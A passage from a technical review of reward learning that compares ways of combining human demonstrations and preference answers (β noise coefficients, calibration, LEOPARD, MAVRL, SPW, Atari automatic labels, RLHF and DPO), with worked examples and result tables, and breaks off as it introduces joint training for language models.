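An example shows why the errors are not symmetrical. Suppose route 1 is worth 2 to the driver, the other routes are worth nothing (hypothesis A), and her true β_P is 1. The system asks her ten times to choose between routes 1 and 2, and she picks route 1 nine times. Under hypothesis C, both routes are worth 2, so she is equally likely to pick either one each time.

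| β_P that the learner assumes | Odds after ten answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 to 1 for A |
| 1 (correct) | 39 to 1 for A |
| 10 | about 470,000 to 1 for C |

Underestimating β tenfold weakens the correct conclusion, but overestimating it tenfold reverses it, because a driver with β_P = 10 would almost never make the one mistake this driver made.

Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain the asymmetry. The most important concerns a person who makes a suboptimal choice: the likelihood of her true reward then falls exponentially as β̂ rises. To prove it, they drop every term from the Boltzmann denominator except that of the best option. This leaves an upper bound on the likelihood of

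exp(−β̂ × (true reward of the best option − true reward of the chosen option)).

In the driver's case the bound is 0.14 at β̂ = 1 and about two in a billion at β̂ = 10.

Another proposition states that the learner becomes more confident as β̂ increases, but the proof covers only the two extremes. With a uniform prior, β̂ = 0 leaves all rewards equally probable, and as β̂ goes to infinity, the posterior keeps only the rewards under which the person's choice was best. Confidence need not rise steadily in between. Suppose the learner is deciding between hypothesis A and a reward under which route 1 is worth 2 and route 2 is worth 1, and the driver takes route 1. The probability of A is 50% at β̂ = 0, 54% at β̂ = 1, and 50% again as β̂ goes to infinity, because route 1 is best under both rewards.

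The remaining proposition is meant to show that underestimates are safe. It states that if the person always chooses optimally, her true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any finite β̂. The proof leaves out the denominator, and the claim is false when it is included. If route 2 is worth 1 to the driver, then at β̂ = 1 her choice of route 1 has a probability of 61% under her true reward and 71% under hypothesis A. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore A, which exaggerates her preference for route 1.

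The weaker claim that no single optimal choice can make the true reward look nearly impossible does hold, because an optimal choice always has a probability of at least one divided by the number of options under that reward. The exaggeration is also often harmless, since a system that acts on hypothesis A still takes route 1. This fits the grid-world results, where the default learner's inferred reward values were further from the true ones when it underestimated β, but its regret hardly changed.

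Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer who can't estimate β well should err on the low side. They tested this on one kind of feedback at a time, and applying it to two kinds together needs care. If a driver's true coefficients are β_D = 0.1 for demonstrations and β_P = 1 for preferences, a designer who cautiously sets β_P to 0.1 gives one demonstration as much influence as one preference answer, instead of a tenth as much. Underestimating the reliability of preference answers therefore gives demonstrations too much weight. A cautious designer should lower both coefficients by the same factor.

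In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a learner misjudges the noise in one of several kinds of feedback. Their method infers a reward from demonstrations, preferences, ratings and stops, with a separate likelihood for each. They made one kind of feedback very noisy while the learner assumed it came from a nearly perfect person. Lower β means noisier feedback. In one test, the demonstrations had a β of 0.1 and the learner assumed 10. In another, the preference answers had a β of 0.01 and the learner assumed 5. A score of 100 means the learner performed about as well as if it had been trained on the true reward.

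| Feedback that the learner misjudged | Score on the "cliff" grid | Score on the "sparse" grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Preference answers | 90 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 38 | 50 |

These are averages over only ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points. The test made the data worse as well as the model wrong, so some of the loss would have occurred even with the right β, but misreading the demonstrations probably accounts for much of it. Learners that used just two of the other three kinds of feedback scored between 71 and 92 on these grids, so ignoring the demonstrations would have been better than trusting them.

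### Mistakes that follow a pattern

People also make systematic mistakes, which the Boltzmann model does not describe. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases to test whether fitting β would still help. A person with myopia gives too little weight to later rewards. A person with extremal bias attends to the most intense moment of a trajectory and neglects the rest. The third bias is optimism or pessimism, which makes a person overestimate or underestimate the probability of good outcomes. Each simulated person chose actions with β = 1 according to her own distorted estimates of their values.

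For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias, but not under optimism. With moderate myopia and extremal bias together, regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted learner and 0.05 for an oracle that knew the exact biases. Fitting β amounts to treating the bias as extra noise, so the learner relies less on feedback it would otherwise misread. For myopic demonstrations, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 narrowed the gap between the default learner and the other two, while raising it to 5 widened the gap.

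Fitting β on a calibration reward can fail because the best β may be different for the real reward. In simulations with unlimited data, the best β was similar across rewards for myopic people but varied much more for optimistic ones. At the most extreme levels of optimism and pessimism, no value of β made a Boltzmann demonstrator behave much like the biased person, whatever her reward.

Even a coefficient that carries over well between rewards may not be enough. With severe myopia, the Boltzmann model described the behaviour closely and β was stable across rewards, yet the fitted learner still did worse than the oracle. All the candidate rewards explained the demonstrations about equally well, so adjusting β could not help distinguish them.

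Biases also affect some kinds of feedback more than others. Someone who is wrong about how the world responds to her actions will plan poor demonstrations, but the mistake does not matter when she compares two finished trajectories. With separate coefficients, a bias that spoils only the demonstrations lowers only β_D.

### Choosing the question and reading the answer

When a learner can choose which kind of feedback to request, β affects both its choice and how it interprets the answer. Ghosal and colleagues first calculated the information gain of the best demonstration, comparison and stop for a person equally reliable at all three. Demonstrations were the most informative at high β. At low β, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, because a noisy demonstrator often picks one of the many options that reveal little, while a comparison can leave those options out. So demonstrations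 aren't always the best feedback to request first, even from a person who is equally reliable at demonstrating and comparing.

They then built four learners to separate the two uses of β. Each used either the true or the default coefficients to choose questions, and either the true or the default ones to interpret the responses.

In the main test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, while the default was 1 for all three. Using the true values to choose questions mattered most, because they led the learner to ask for comparisons. Interpreting the comparisons with β = 1 then did little harm, because it only underestimated how reliable the person was.

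In a second test, the true β values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the default was 10. The default learner did badly mainly because it treated demonstrations as ten times more reliable than they were. Its choice of questions was less of a problem, since it still asked mostly for demonstrations, the most reliable source. In a third test, comparisons were the most reliable source and the default overestimated all three. Using the right β then mattered both for choosing questions and for interpreting the answers.

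Ghosal and colleagues take these results as evidence against the rule of starting with demonstrations and fine-tuning with comparisons, and they cite DemPref as an example. The results do show that the rule can fail. But the default learner gives demonstrations and comparisons the same coefficient, whereas DemPref sets β_D far below β_P. The tests are therefore stronger evidence against uniform defaults than against a low demonstration weight chosen by a designer who knows something about the demonstrators.

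### A study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also recruited seven people to give feedback on the coloured grid. For each of five reward functions, participants gave five demonstrations and answered five comparisons. The screen showed them how many points each colour was worth.

The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard and comparisons easy. In demonstrations, participants steered a marker with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and if they did not press a key in time, the marker kept moving in its last direction. When comparing trajectories, they had as long as they liked, and the screen showed how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour.

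To test each reward function, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on a participant's responses to the other four. They compared the result with a default of β = 1.

| Feedback used to infer the reward | p-value for fitted against default β |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.02 |
| Comparisons only | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | 0.0001 |

Fitting the noise level improved the results for demonstrations and helped most when the learner could choose what to ask for. It made no significant difference for comparisons, which participants answered nearly optimally.

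The study shows that β can transfer from one reward to another for real people, at least on a simple grid, but it is weak evidence about the size of the benefit. The published averages treat the seven participants' 35 trials as separate observations, although five trials from the same person are likely to resemble each other. If the significance tests did the same, the p-values are too low. The size of the gap also depends on how far the default β of 1 was from the true value, which on this grid reflects both the awkward controls and the scale of the points. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the extra time and effort a demonstration may take compared with a comparison.

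### Estimating β without a known reward

The main objection to calibration is that researchers can't easily give a person a known reward. A participant can follow a table of points for coloured squares, but a driver who dislikes motorways can't start to like them on request. She may also take more or less care when pursuing a goal that is not her own, in which case the fitted β doesn't describe how she pursues her own goals. Ghosal and colleagues accept that calibration may be difficult outside settings such as driving simulators, and say they chose it for simplicity.

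An alternative is to estimate the reward and the noise together from ordinary feedback. The learner gives each coefficient its own prior and computes a joint posterior:

P(r, β_D, β_P | feedback) ∝ P(r) P(β_D) P(β_P) × (demonstration likelihoods) × (preference likelihoods).

Averaging over the coefficients gives a belief about the reward that allows for uncertainty about the noise. Ghosal and colleagues suggest averaging over the rewards to estimate the noise, as a practical replacement for calibration.

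Suppose a system knows that one route is worth 2 to a driver and the others are worth 0, but doesn't know which route she values. She takes route 1 in six of ten drives and picks it in nine of ten comparisons with another route. Route 1 is very probably her favourite, and if it is, the best fits are β_D = 0.75 for her drives and β_P = 1.10 for her comparisons. The system has learned that her drives are noisier than her comparisons without anyone giving her an artificial goal.

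According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), β cannot be identified without a calibration reward. The example avoids this problem by assuming the scale of the reward. Without that assumption, the example would still give the ratio of the two coefficients, 0.68.

The learner can find the ratio only if the two sources overlap in what they reveal about the reward. If the driver's demonstrations reveal only whether she likes short or long drives, and her preference answers reveal only whether she likes motorways or back roads, the learner can't tell a noisy demonstrator from one who cares little about length. Limiting the overall size of the reward doesn't solve this. The designer needs some preference questions about length, or some demonstrations that involve a choice between motorways and back roads.

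*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates both the reward and the reliability of feedback from preference answers by people whose reliability differs. It models the reward as a weighted sum of features and the reliability of a person or context x as ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x), where ψ₀ and ψ are known functions. The method estimates γ along with the reward weights. ψ₀ must not be zero everywhere, because otherwise the method could not separate the reliability from the reward difference it multiplies.

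The same device could work for two kinds of feedback. If a designer fixes β_P at 1 and writes β_D as 1 + γ, the reward is measured in units of preference noise and γ is the difference in reliability between demonstrations and preferences. However, while fitting either the reward or the reliability to comparisons is a convex problem when the other is fixed, fitting both together need not be. A fitting procedure may then reach different answers from different starting points.

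A further option is to collect a few absolute judgements. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer from a language model an average reward r and a spread s, assuming that people's opinions of it follow a normal distribution. To fix the common scale of r and s, which preferences leave open, it adds two anchors, which are the probabilities that an answer exceeds two set thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve,

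s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 1 and 3, and an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding the lower one and a 16% chance of exceeding the higher one. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −1, so the spread is 1 and the average reward is 2. In a simulation, the method recovered both quantities, while methods that used only preferences did not. People giving these judgements can apply their own standards instead of adopting an artificial reward, but the thresholds have to mean the same thing throughout.

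These two methods estimate noise in preference data and do not use demonstrations. Baur and colleagues combine demonstrations with preferences, but they set each β by hand. They note that their method could instead infer these coefficients if a designer supplied plausible priors. Their experiments use only simulated feedback, so they do not show whether joint estimation would work with real demonstrators.

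Joint estimation can also confuse inattention with indifference. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The paper models this with a separate β for each feature of the task. A feature with a true weight near 0 and a feature with a β near 0 produce the same demonstrations, so the data cannot separate them.

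In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot finds features that vary unusually widely across the demonstrations, names one that it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. The learner then assigns a high β to that feature in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after the robot named a feature raised the normalized reward by 0.021 on average. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned. The high and low values of β were tuned on simulated feedback. Participants were told in advance which features mattered, so the study did not test whether asking can reveal that a person doesn't care about a feature.

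A low estimate of β can also mean that the learner's set of possible rewards does not include the one the person wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot that can represent only one preference, how close to the table it should carry a mug. When a person pushes the arm closer to the table, the estimated β rises and the robot learns the correct weight. When she turns the mug upright, a robot with a fixed β misreads the push as a preference about height, and its behaviour oscillates. Estimating β greatly reduces this error, because the robot treats a correction it cannot explain as unreliable. But even though the person's correction was accurate, the robot still does not learn to keep the mug upright, because its reward function cannot represent that preference at any value of β.

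## Putting both sources into one form so that no separate weight is set by hand

Measuring β takes calibration data or a joint estimate, and either can go wrong. Several methods try to avoid weighing the two sources against each other by converting demonstrations and preference answers into the same kind of data and fitting one reward to all of it. The simplest conversion treats a demonstration as preferred to whatever the system has done so far, which produces preference pairs without asking anyone a question. But each of these methods still weights the sources, whether through the number of pairs that one demonstration generates, an assumed β, or the way the learner draws its training batches.

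### Automatic labels in nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. An expert game tester recorded three to nine demonstrations of each game. An annotator also compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward from these preferences using the Bradley–Terry model. In most runs, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons instead of a person.

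The agent began by imitating the demonstrations, so the annotator had something better than random play to compare. For the rest of training, an extra term in the agent's objective kept the estimated value of the demonstrator's actions above the alternatives by a fixed margin. In some runs the demonstrations also trained the reward network. A program paired each clip from the annotator's first 500 comparisons with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 automatic labels to the annotator's 500 answers. The annotator then answered another 6,300 questions about the agent's later play, but the program generated no more labels.

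Ibarz and colleagues compared imitation alone, preference answers alone, both together, and both with automatic labels. Demonstrations and answers together beat imitation on every game except Private Eye. Demonstrations mattered most in games where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress. Points are so rare in these games that most pairs of clips contain none, which gives the annotator no reason to prefer either clip.

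Automatic labels helped on the same kind of game, including Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. On Private Eye, preference answers made the agent perform much worse than plain imitation unless the reward network was also trained on the automatic labels. The labels hurt performance on Breakout, where the demonstrator never tunnelled the ball behind the wall.

The published scores for six of the games show how much the results depended on the demonstrator. The two right-hand columns give scores for agents trained with all 6,800 answers.

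| Game | Demonstrator's average | Answers alone | Answers, demonstrations and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because there were only three runs per condition. Ibarz and colleagues count demonstrations as a clear benefit on Q\*bert, a clear harm on Enduro and a possible harm on Seaquest, out of these six games. On Enduro, the agent outperformed the demonstrator in every condition, so continuing to imitate him limited its performance. The imitation term had a loss coefficient of 1 in every game. When the researchers gradually removed the term during training, performance improved on Enduro but got worse on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so no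 single schedule suited all the games.

The reward network had no such coefficient, but the number of automatic labels had the same effect. Each training batch was a uniform sample of all the labelled pairs. The demonstrations supplied two thirds of those pairs at the start but 13% by the end, because only the annotator was still adding pairs. Each demonstration's influence also depended on how many there were, since they shared 1,000 automatic labels. The five demonstrations on Montezuma's Revenge supplied 200 labels each, and the three on Pong supplied about 333 each.

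To limit the damage from wrong labels, Ibarz and colleagues assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time, and replaced the Bradley–Terry probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. The contractors who acted as human annotators made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. In simulations, similar error rates had little effect on most games but did serious harm on Montezuma's Revenge, where human answers had worked much worse than the program's. The contractors also marked the agent down for dying, which the game's score does not do, so the agent became passive.

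Automatic labels can be wrong in a different way. A random clip of a good player may show nothing useful, but the program still labels it as the better clip. Such errors are more likely to follow a pattern than a contractor's mistakes are, so an allowance for random answers describes them poorly.

### LEOPARD: a demonstration as one choice from many

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, convert demonstrations without generating separate pairs. Their method, LEOPARD, writes every piece of feedback as a partial ordering, a list of which trajectories are better than which others. It need not rank every trajectory. For each trajectory ξ that has others below it, the likelihood contains one factor:

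exp(β r(ξ)) / (exp(β r(ξ)) + Σ exp(β r(ξ′))), summing over every ξ′ that the feedback places below ξ.

A preference answer ranks one trajectory below another, and its factor is the Bradley–Terry formula. A demonstration ranks above all the agent's recorded trajectories. This is the reward-rational choice model with a smaller choice set, so the sum is over the recorded trajectories instead of every possible trajectory, which would be impractical. If the person also ranks her demonstrations, each one ranks above the worse ones too. She can also give negative demonstrations, which show how not to do the task and rank below everything the agent has done.

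The formula counts positive and negative demonstrations differently. If the agent has 50 recorded trajectories, a positive demonstration adds one factor with 51 options, while a negative demonstration adds 50 factors with two options each, because each of the agent's trajectories ranks above it. To limit this difference in training, Brown and colleagues treat the agent's trajectories as available in excess and make those trajectories' total influence proportional to that of another source, such as the positive demonstrations. The designer still sets a weight by choosing that source and proportion.

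Trajectory length also affects the balance between the two sources, because a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards. In the Half Cheetah task, a demonstration has 1,000 steps and each option in a preference question has 32. Until the model fits a demonstration, that demonstration's factor in the likelihood can affect about 31 times as many step rewards as a preference answer does. The formula allows a different β for each source, so a designer could compensate with a lower β for demonstrations, but someone has to choose that value.

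Other natural ways of turning demonstrations into choices imply other weights. Brown and colleagues considered a single comparison between the average demonstration and the average agent trajectory, in which a hundred demonstrations would count as one choice. They also considered adding up the probabilities of choosing each demonstration. A learner can satisfy that version by rating one demonstration highly without fitting the rest, and training then reinforces whichever demonstration happened to be rated highest at the start. LEOPARD's likelihood rules this out, because a total loss below log 2 means the learned reward agrees with every ordering in the feedback.

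That guarantee is only useful if the orderings are true. LEOPARD assumes that a demonstration is better than anything the agent will ever do, so in a game like Enduro it would penalize the agent for outperforming the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues had a similar problem in Cliff Walking, a grid task in which a wrong step sends the agent over a cliff. An untrained agent can do as badly there as a negative demonstration, so they dropped the assumption that the agent is always better.

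The LEOPARD experiments covered four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each. The positive demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward, and a noisy simulated person answered the preference questions. To keep feedback scarce, the runs with both sources used half as many demonstrations as LEOPARD needed to do moderately well from demonstrations alone, and half as many answers as it needed to do so from preferences alone.

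They compared LEOPARD with two other ways of using both sources. Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences (AILP) trains one reward network both to tell demonstrations from the agent's behaviour and to fit the preference answers. The other baseline learns a reward from demonstrations with DeepIRL and then fine-tunes it on preference answers. The table gives the final true reward, and its last column shows the better baseline at its best setting.

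| Task | LEOPARD, both sources | LEOPARD, demonstrations only | LEOPARD, answers only | Best baseline, both sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 5,020 | 4,960 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 580 | −252 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −34 | −163 | −684 |
| Ant | 2,630 | 3,000 | 1,510 | 150 |

LEOPARD outperforms the baselines by a large margin, but the comparison somewhat favours it. It received demonstration rankings, which the baselines could not use, and Brown and colleagues chose the amounts of feedback to suit it. They also removed extreme runs from the Cliff Walking results, including two of LEOPARD's 16.

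A second training stage without demonstrations can undo what the reward model learned in the first. In these results, DeepIRL trained on demonstrations alone scored higher on all four tasks than DeepIRL followed by preference fine-tuning. The staged version had half as many demonstrations, which may explain part of the gap, but on Ant the best score fell from 1,780 to −766.

The case for mixing the sources is weaker. With both sources, LEOPARD did better than with demonstrations alone on two tasks and worse on the other two, and most of these differences are within the margin of error. Adding negative demonstrations to positive ones gave the highest score on Cliff Walking, 883, but cut the score on Ant from 3,000 to 754. A common form lets a learner accept every kind of feedback, but does not ensure that adding more kinds improves its performance.

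### MAVRL: one reward behind several likelihoods

Converting everything into orderings discards some information. For example, a rating of four out of five contains more information than a ranking of one trajectory above another. MAVRL, a method by Baur and colleagues, keeps each kind of feedback in its original form, and the different kinds share only the reward.

Preference answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and demonstrations follow the action-by-action Boltzmann model. For a rating from 1 to K, the method learns a set of cutpoints ψ and uses

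P(rating k) = F(ψ_k − r(ξ)) − F(ψ_{k−1} − r(ξ)),

where F is the logistic curve. A trajectory probably gets a 4 if its reward lies between the third and fourth cutpoints. For a stop, the probability that the person intervenes at a given step is 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall). The shortfall is how far the agent's actions fell below the best ones available, with older mistakes counting for less, and λ measures how strict the person is.

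Calculating the exact posterior over all rewards would take too long, so MAVRL approximates it by variational inference, which means searching a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. Here the family is a normal distribution for the reward of each action in each state. One neural network outputs the mean and spread for any state and action, so the learner does not have to fit each of them separately. This sharing is what "amortised" refers to. A second network estimates Q, the long-run value of each action, which the likelihoods of demonstrations and stops require. Training maximizes

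Σ over kinds of feedback (average log-likelihood of that kind) − λ_KL × (divergence from the prior) + λ_TD × (agreement between the reward and Q).

Baur and colleagues argue that this removes the need to balance the sources by hand, because the data and the noise models determine how much each source counts. That is true of an exact posterior, where every item adds its own term. But the objective as written averages over the items within each kind of feedback, so on the grid tasks the learner's one demonstration counted as much as all 64 preference answers together. In two of the control tasks, with 4 demonstrations and 256 answers, each demonstration again counted as much as 64 answers. On Lunar Lander, with 32 demonstrations and 256 answers, each counted as much as 8. Nobody chose these ratios as weights; they follow from how much of each kind of feedback the researchers collected.

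The coefficient λ_TD is a less obvious weight. Preferences train the reward network directly, but demonstrations train Q and affect the reward only through the term that makes Q and the reward agree. λ_TD scales that term, so if it were zero, demonstrations would have no effect on the reward network. Baur and colleagues tuned λ_TD for each task and each mixture of feedback, and report that performance is stable over a broad range of values. Each β is also an assumption, and in the main experiments the learner had the correct values.

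The main results are averages over ten runs. They use the same scale as the tests of misjudged noise, where training on the true reward scores 100 and random behaviour scores 0.

| Task | Preference answers | Demonstrations | Both | Both, with ratings and stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 59 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Sparse grid | 80 | 95 | 90 | 100 |
| Trap grid | 78 | 47 | 77 | 95 |
| Acrobot | 74 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
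| CartPole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 48 | 116 | 76 | 94 |

Using all four kinds was a safe choice on every task. Combining only demonstrations and preference answers helped little. On most tasks the pair roughly matched the better of the two sources, which is still useful to a designer who does not know in advance which source will be better. But on Lunar Lander, adding 256 answers to the demonstrations cut the score from 116 to 76. Extra data should not hurt on average when the noise model is correct and the inference is exact, so the drop probably comes from the approximation or the training.

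The runs with more kinds of feedback also had more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total and used a search to choose how to split it among the kinds, combinations still did well on the control tasks, but on the grids a single informative kind often did better than a combination.

The evidence for fitting one shared reward is stronger. The simpler method of training a separate reward on each kind of feedback and averaging the results scored 55 on the cliff grid, 47 on the trap grid and 60 on Lunar Lander, far below MAVRL with the same four kinds of feedback. Separately trained rewards can differ in scale, so the one with the largest values can dominate the average. MAVRL was also about 30 times faster on the grids than a standard sampling method for approximating the posterior.

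### Using demonstrations to decide which steps deserve credit

Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW) gives demonstrations a different job. A person who prefers one robot trajectory to another does not say which of its steps made the difference. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations to guess. For each step of a trajectory in a preference question, SPW finds the most similar step in the demonstrations and measures the distance d between them. It then gives step t the weight

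w_t = exp(−d_t / τ) / Σ exp(−d_s / τ), summing over all steps s of that trajectory.

The trajectory's reward is the weighted sum of its step rewards, which replaces the usual unweighted sum in the Bradley–Terry formula. If three steps lie at distances 0, 0.7 and 1.4 from the demonstration and τ is 0.7, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. A very large τ gives every step the same weight, so the demonstration has no influence.

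So τ is the remaining weight, and a designer has to set it. Gao and colleagues tried five values and found that 0.7 worked best. The right value depends on how they measure distance, since doubling every distance has the same effect as halving τ.

They tested SPW on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with a single demonstration and 100 or 200 preference answers. They compared it with alternatives including a method based on D-REX, an earlier technique for ranking trajectories automatically. This method generates extra pairs in which the demonstration beats an ordinary trajectory, much as Ibarz and colleagues did. These are success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

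| Method | 100 answers | 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preference answers only | 45% | 42% |
| Imitate first, then learn from answers | 42% | 41% |
| Train the reward on the demonstration first, then on answers | 30% | 31% |
| Add generated pairs (D-REX) | 47% | 45% |
| SPW | 62% | 69% |

With 200 answers, SPW had the highest success rate of these methods on all eight tasks. In a small test with 200 real human answers per task, SPW closed a box 56% of the time, against 2% for D-REX, and swept an object into a hole 70% of the time, against 40%. Gao and colleagues also tested a variant that used the same step weights in an additional loss term instead of inside the Bradley–Terry formula. On the sweep task with 200 answers, this variant succeeded 37% of the time and SPW 75%, which suggests that avoiding a second loss term helped.

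D-REX did slightly worse with 200 answers than with 100. Gao and colleagues suspect that the generated pairs conflicted with the true preferences, but the learner that used only preference answers, with no generated pairs, declined by about as much. Results also varied widely between the five runs in each condition, so the decline is weak evidence of a conflict.

SPW can also assign credit to the wrong steps, because similarity to a demonstration is a better guide to what makes a trajectory good than to what makes it bad. Suppose a person rejects a three-step trajectory because its last step is a collision. The other two steps match the demonstration exactly, and the collision is at distance 2.1. With τ at 0.7, the collision gets 2.4% of the weight, whereas equal weighting would give it 33%. The learner can still learn that the collision was bad, since the preferred trajectory also contains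 steps like the demonstrator's, but much more slowly.

### One demonstration against ten answers

The example of the driver with four routes shows how much the choice of common form matters. As before, only route 1 has any value (2) under hypothesis A, and only route 2 does under hypothesis B. The driver demonstrates route 1 once. The system also has 50 recordings of its own drives, all along route 2. It then asks her ten times to choose between routes 1 and 2, and she picks route 2 every time. Every β is 1.

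Suppose a program pairs her demonstration with each of the 50 recordings and labels the demonstration as the better of the two. Each pair adds 2 to the log-odds for A, for a total of 100, while her ten answers subtract 20. The learner becomes almost certain that she prefers route 1, although she has chosen it once and rejected it ten times. She would have to reject it 50 times to restore even odds.

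| How the learner treats the demonstration | From the demonstration | From the ten answers | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| As 50 generated pairs | +100 | −20 | +80 |
| As one choice from 51 drives (LEOPARD) | +3.9 | −20 | −16.1 |
| As one choice from four routes (exact posterior) | +2 | −20 | −18 |
| As one choice from four routes, with averages within each source (MAVRL's objective) | +2 | −2 | 0 |
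| As a guide to which steps matter (SPW) | 0 | −20 | −20 |

The 50 pairs outweigh the answers because the learner counts the driver's one decision 50 times. Ibarz and colleagues' allowance for random answers does not help much, because it reduces the value of every pair from 2 to about 1.7, whether a person or a program labelled it.

Ibarz and colleagues could reply that such a conflict should be rare in their set-up. They compared demonstrations only with clips from the start of training, when the agent played badly, so most of the automatic labels were probably right. They also collected nearly seven answers for every automatic label, enough to outweigh the labels wherever the two kept disagreeing. This defence is fair for Montezuma's Revenge but weaker for Breakout, where the labels favoured a demonstrator with a poor strategy. A designer who expects such cases could give each of the 50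 pairs a loss coefficient of 1/50. The demonstration would then add 2, as in the exact posterior, but the designer would again be setting a weight by hand.

LEOPARD does not need that correction for positive demonstrations. With a single recording, the driver's demonstration would add 2, and as the number of recordings grows, its contribution approaches 4 without reaching it. One demonstration can therefore never outweigh two of her answers. This limit depends on the assumed β. If β_D were 0.1, the demonstration would add only 0.4. The limit does not apply to negative demonstrations. If she had shown route 2 as an example of a bad drive, and the 50 recordings were all along route 1, the likelihood would again contain 50 factors worth 2 each, before any adjustment in training.

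For MAVRL, the tie results from averaging. Baur and colleagues could multiply each average by the number of items behind it, which would restore the total of −18 and leave only the βs to justify. They could also defend the averages by arguing that a few careful demonstrations should not disappear among hundreds of quick answers. But they would then be deciding how much each source should count, and the common form was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

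With SPW, the driver's demonstration cannot outweigh her answers, because it adds no evidence about which route she prefers. Each drive in this example is a single step, so there is also no credit to divide. The disadvantage is that before she has answered any questions, SPW is still at even odds, while LEOPARD already favours route 1 because of her drive.

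## Sharing one training objective between demonstrations and preferences in language models

Most language model developers train on demonstrations and preferences in stages, and they seldom convert the two into a common form. The model first imitates written answers and then learns from comparisons, and each stage has its own objective. Because no objective contains both sources, developers don't have to choose a coefficient to weight one against the other. But the later stage can undo much of the earlier one, and since 2024 several groups have proposed training on both sources at once.

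### The usual sequence

The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. Here x is a question, y is an answer and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x.

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model to maximize the average of log π(y | x) over answers that people have written.
2. The developer fits a reward model r to preference answers by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with β_P set to 1.
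3. The developer uses reinforcement learning to maximize the average reward of the model's own answers, minus κ times the KL divergence from a reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the reference is usually the SFT model.

This list uses κ for the penalty that papers on language models usually call β. The developer chooses this penalty, and it does not describe how reliable the raters are.

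*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, still fits the reward model to the preference dataset alone. The loss in stage 2 has no term for the demonstrations, so it doesn't penalize a reward model that rates them all poorly. Demonstrations affect the final model by determining where stage 3 starts and which reference it has to stay close to.

That influence can still be large. The exact solution of stage 3 is

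π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / κ),

so the log-odds between two answers are their log-odds under the SFT model plus their difference in reward divided by κ. Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions about tax. Its experts mostly wrote short answers, and the SFT model gives a short answer 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time. The raters liked long answers better, and the reward model scores them 1 higher. With κ = 2, the final model gives a long answer 29% of the time. With κ = 0.5 the figure is 65%, and with κ = 0.1 it is more than 99.9%. The developer who sets κ is therefore deciding how much the demonstrations count, even though the usual purpose of the penalty is to keep the model from drifting.

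Direct preference optimization merges the last two stages. It uses the solution above to write the reward as κ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the question, and puts this into the Bradley–Terry loss. This removes the separate reward model, but the demonstrations still affect training only through the starting point and π_ref.

### One reward fitted to both sources

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, objected that this sequence wastes data. They also pointed to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, because the developer fits the reward model to a fixed set of answers and then applies it to the new answers that the policy learns to write. Their alternative, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), fits one reward to both sources:

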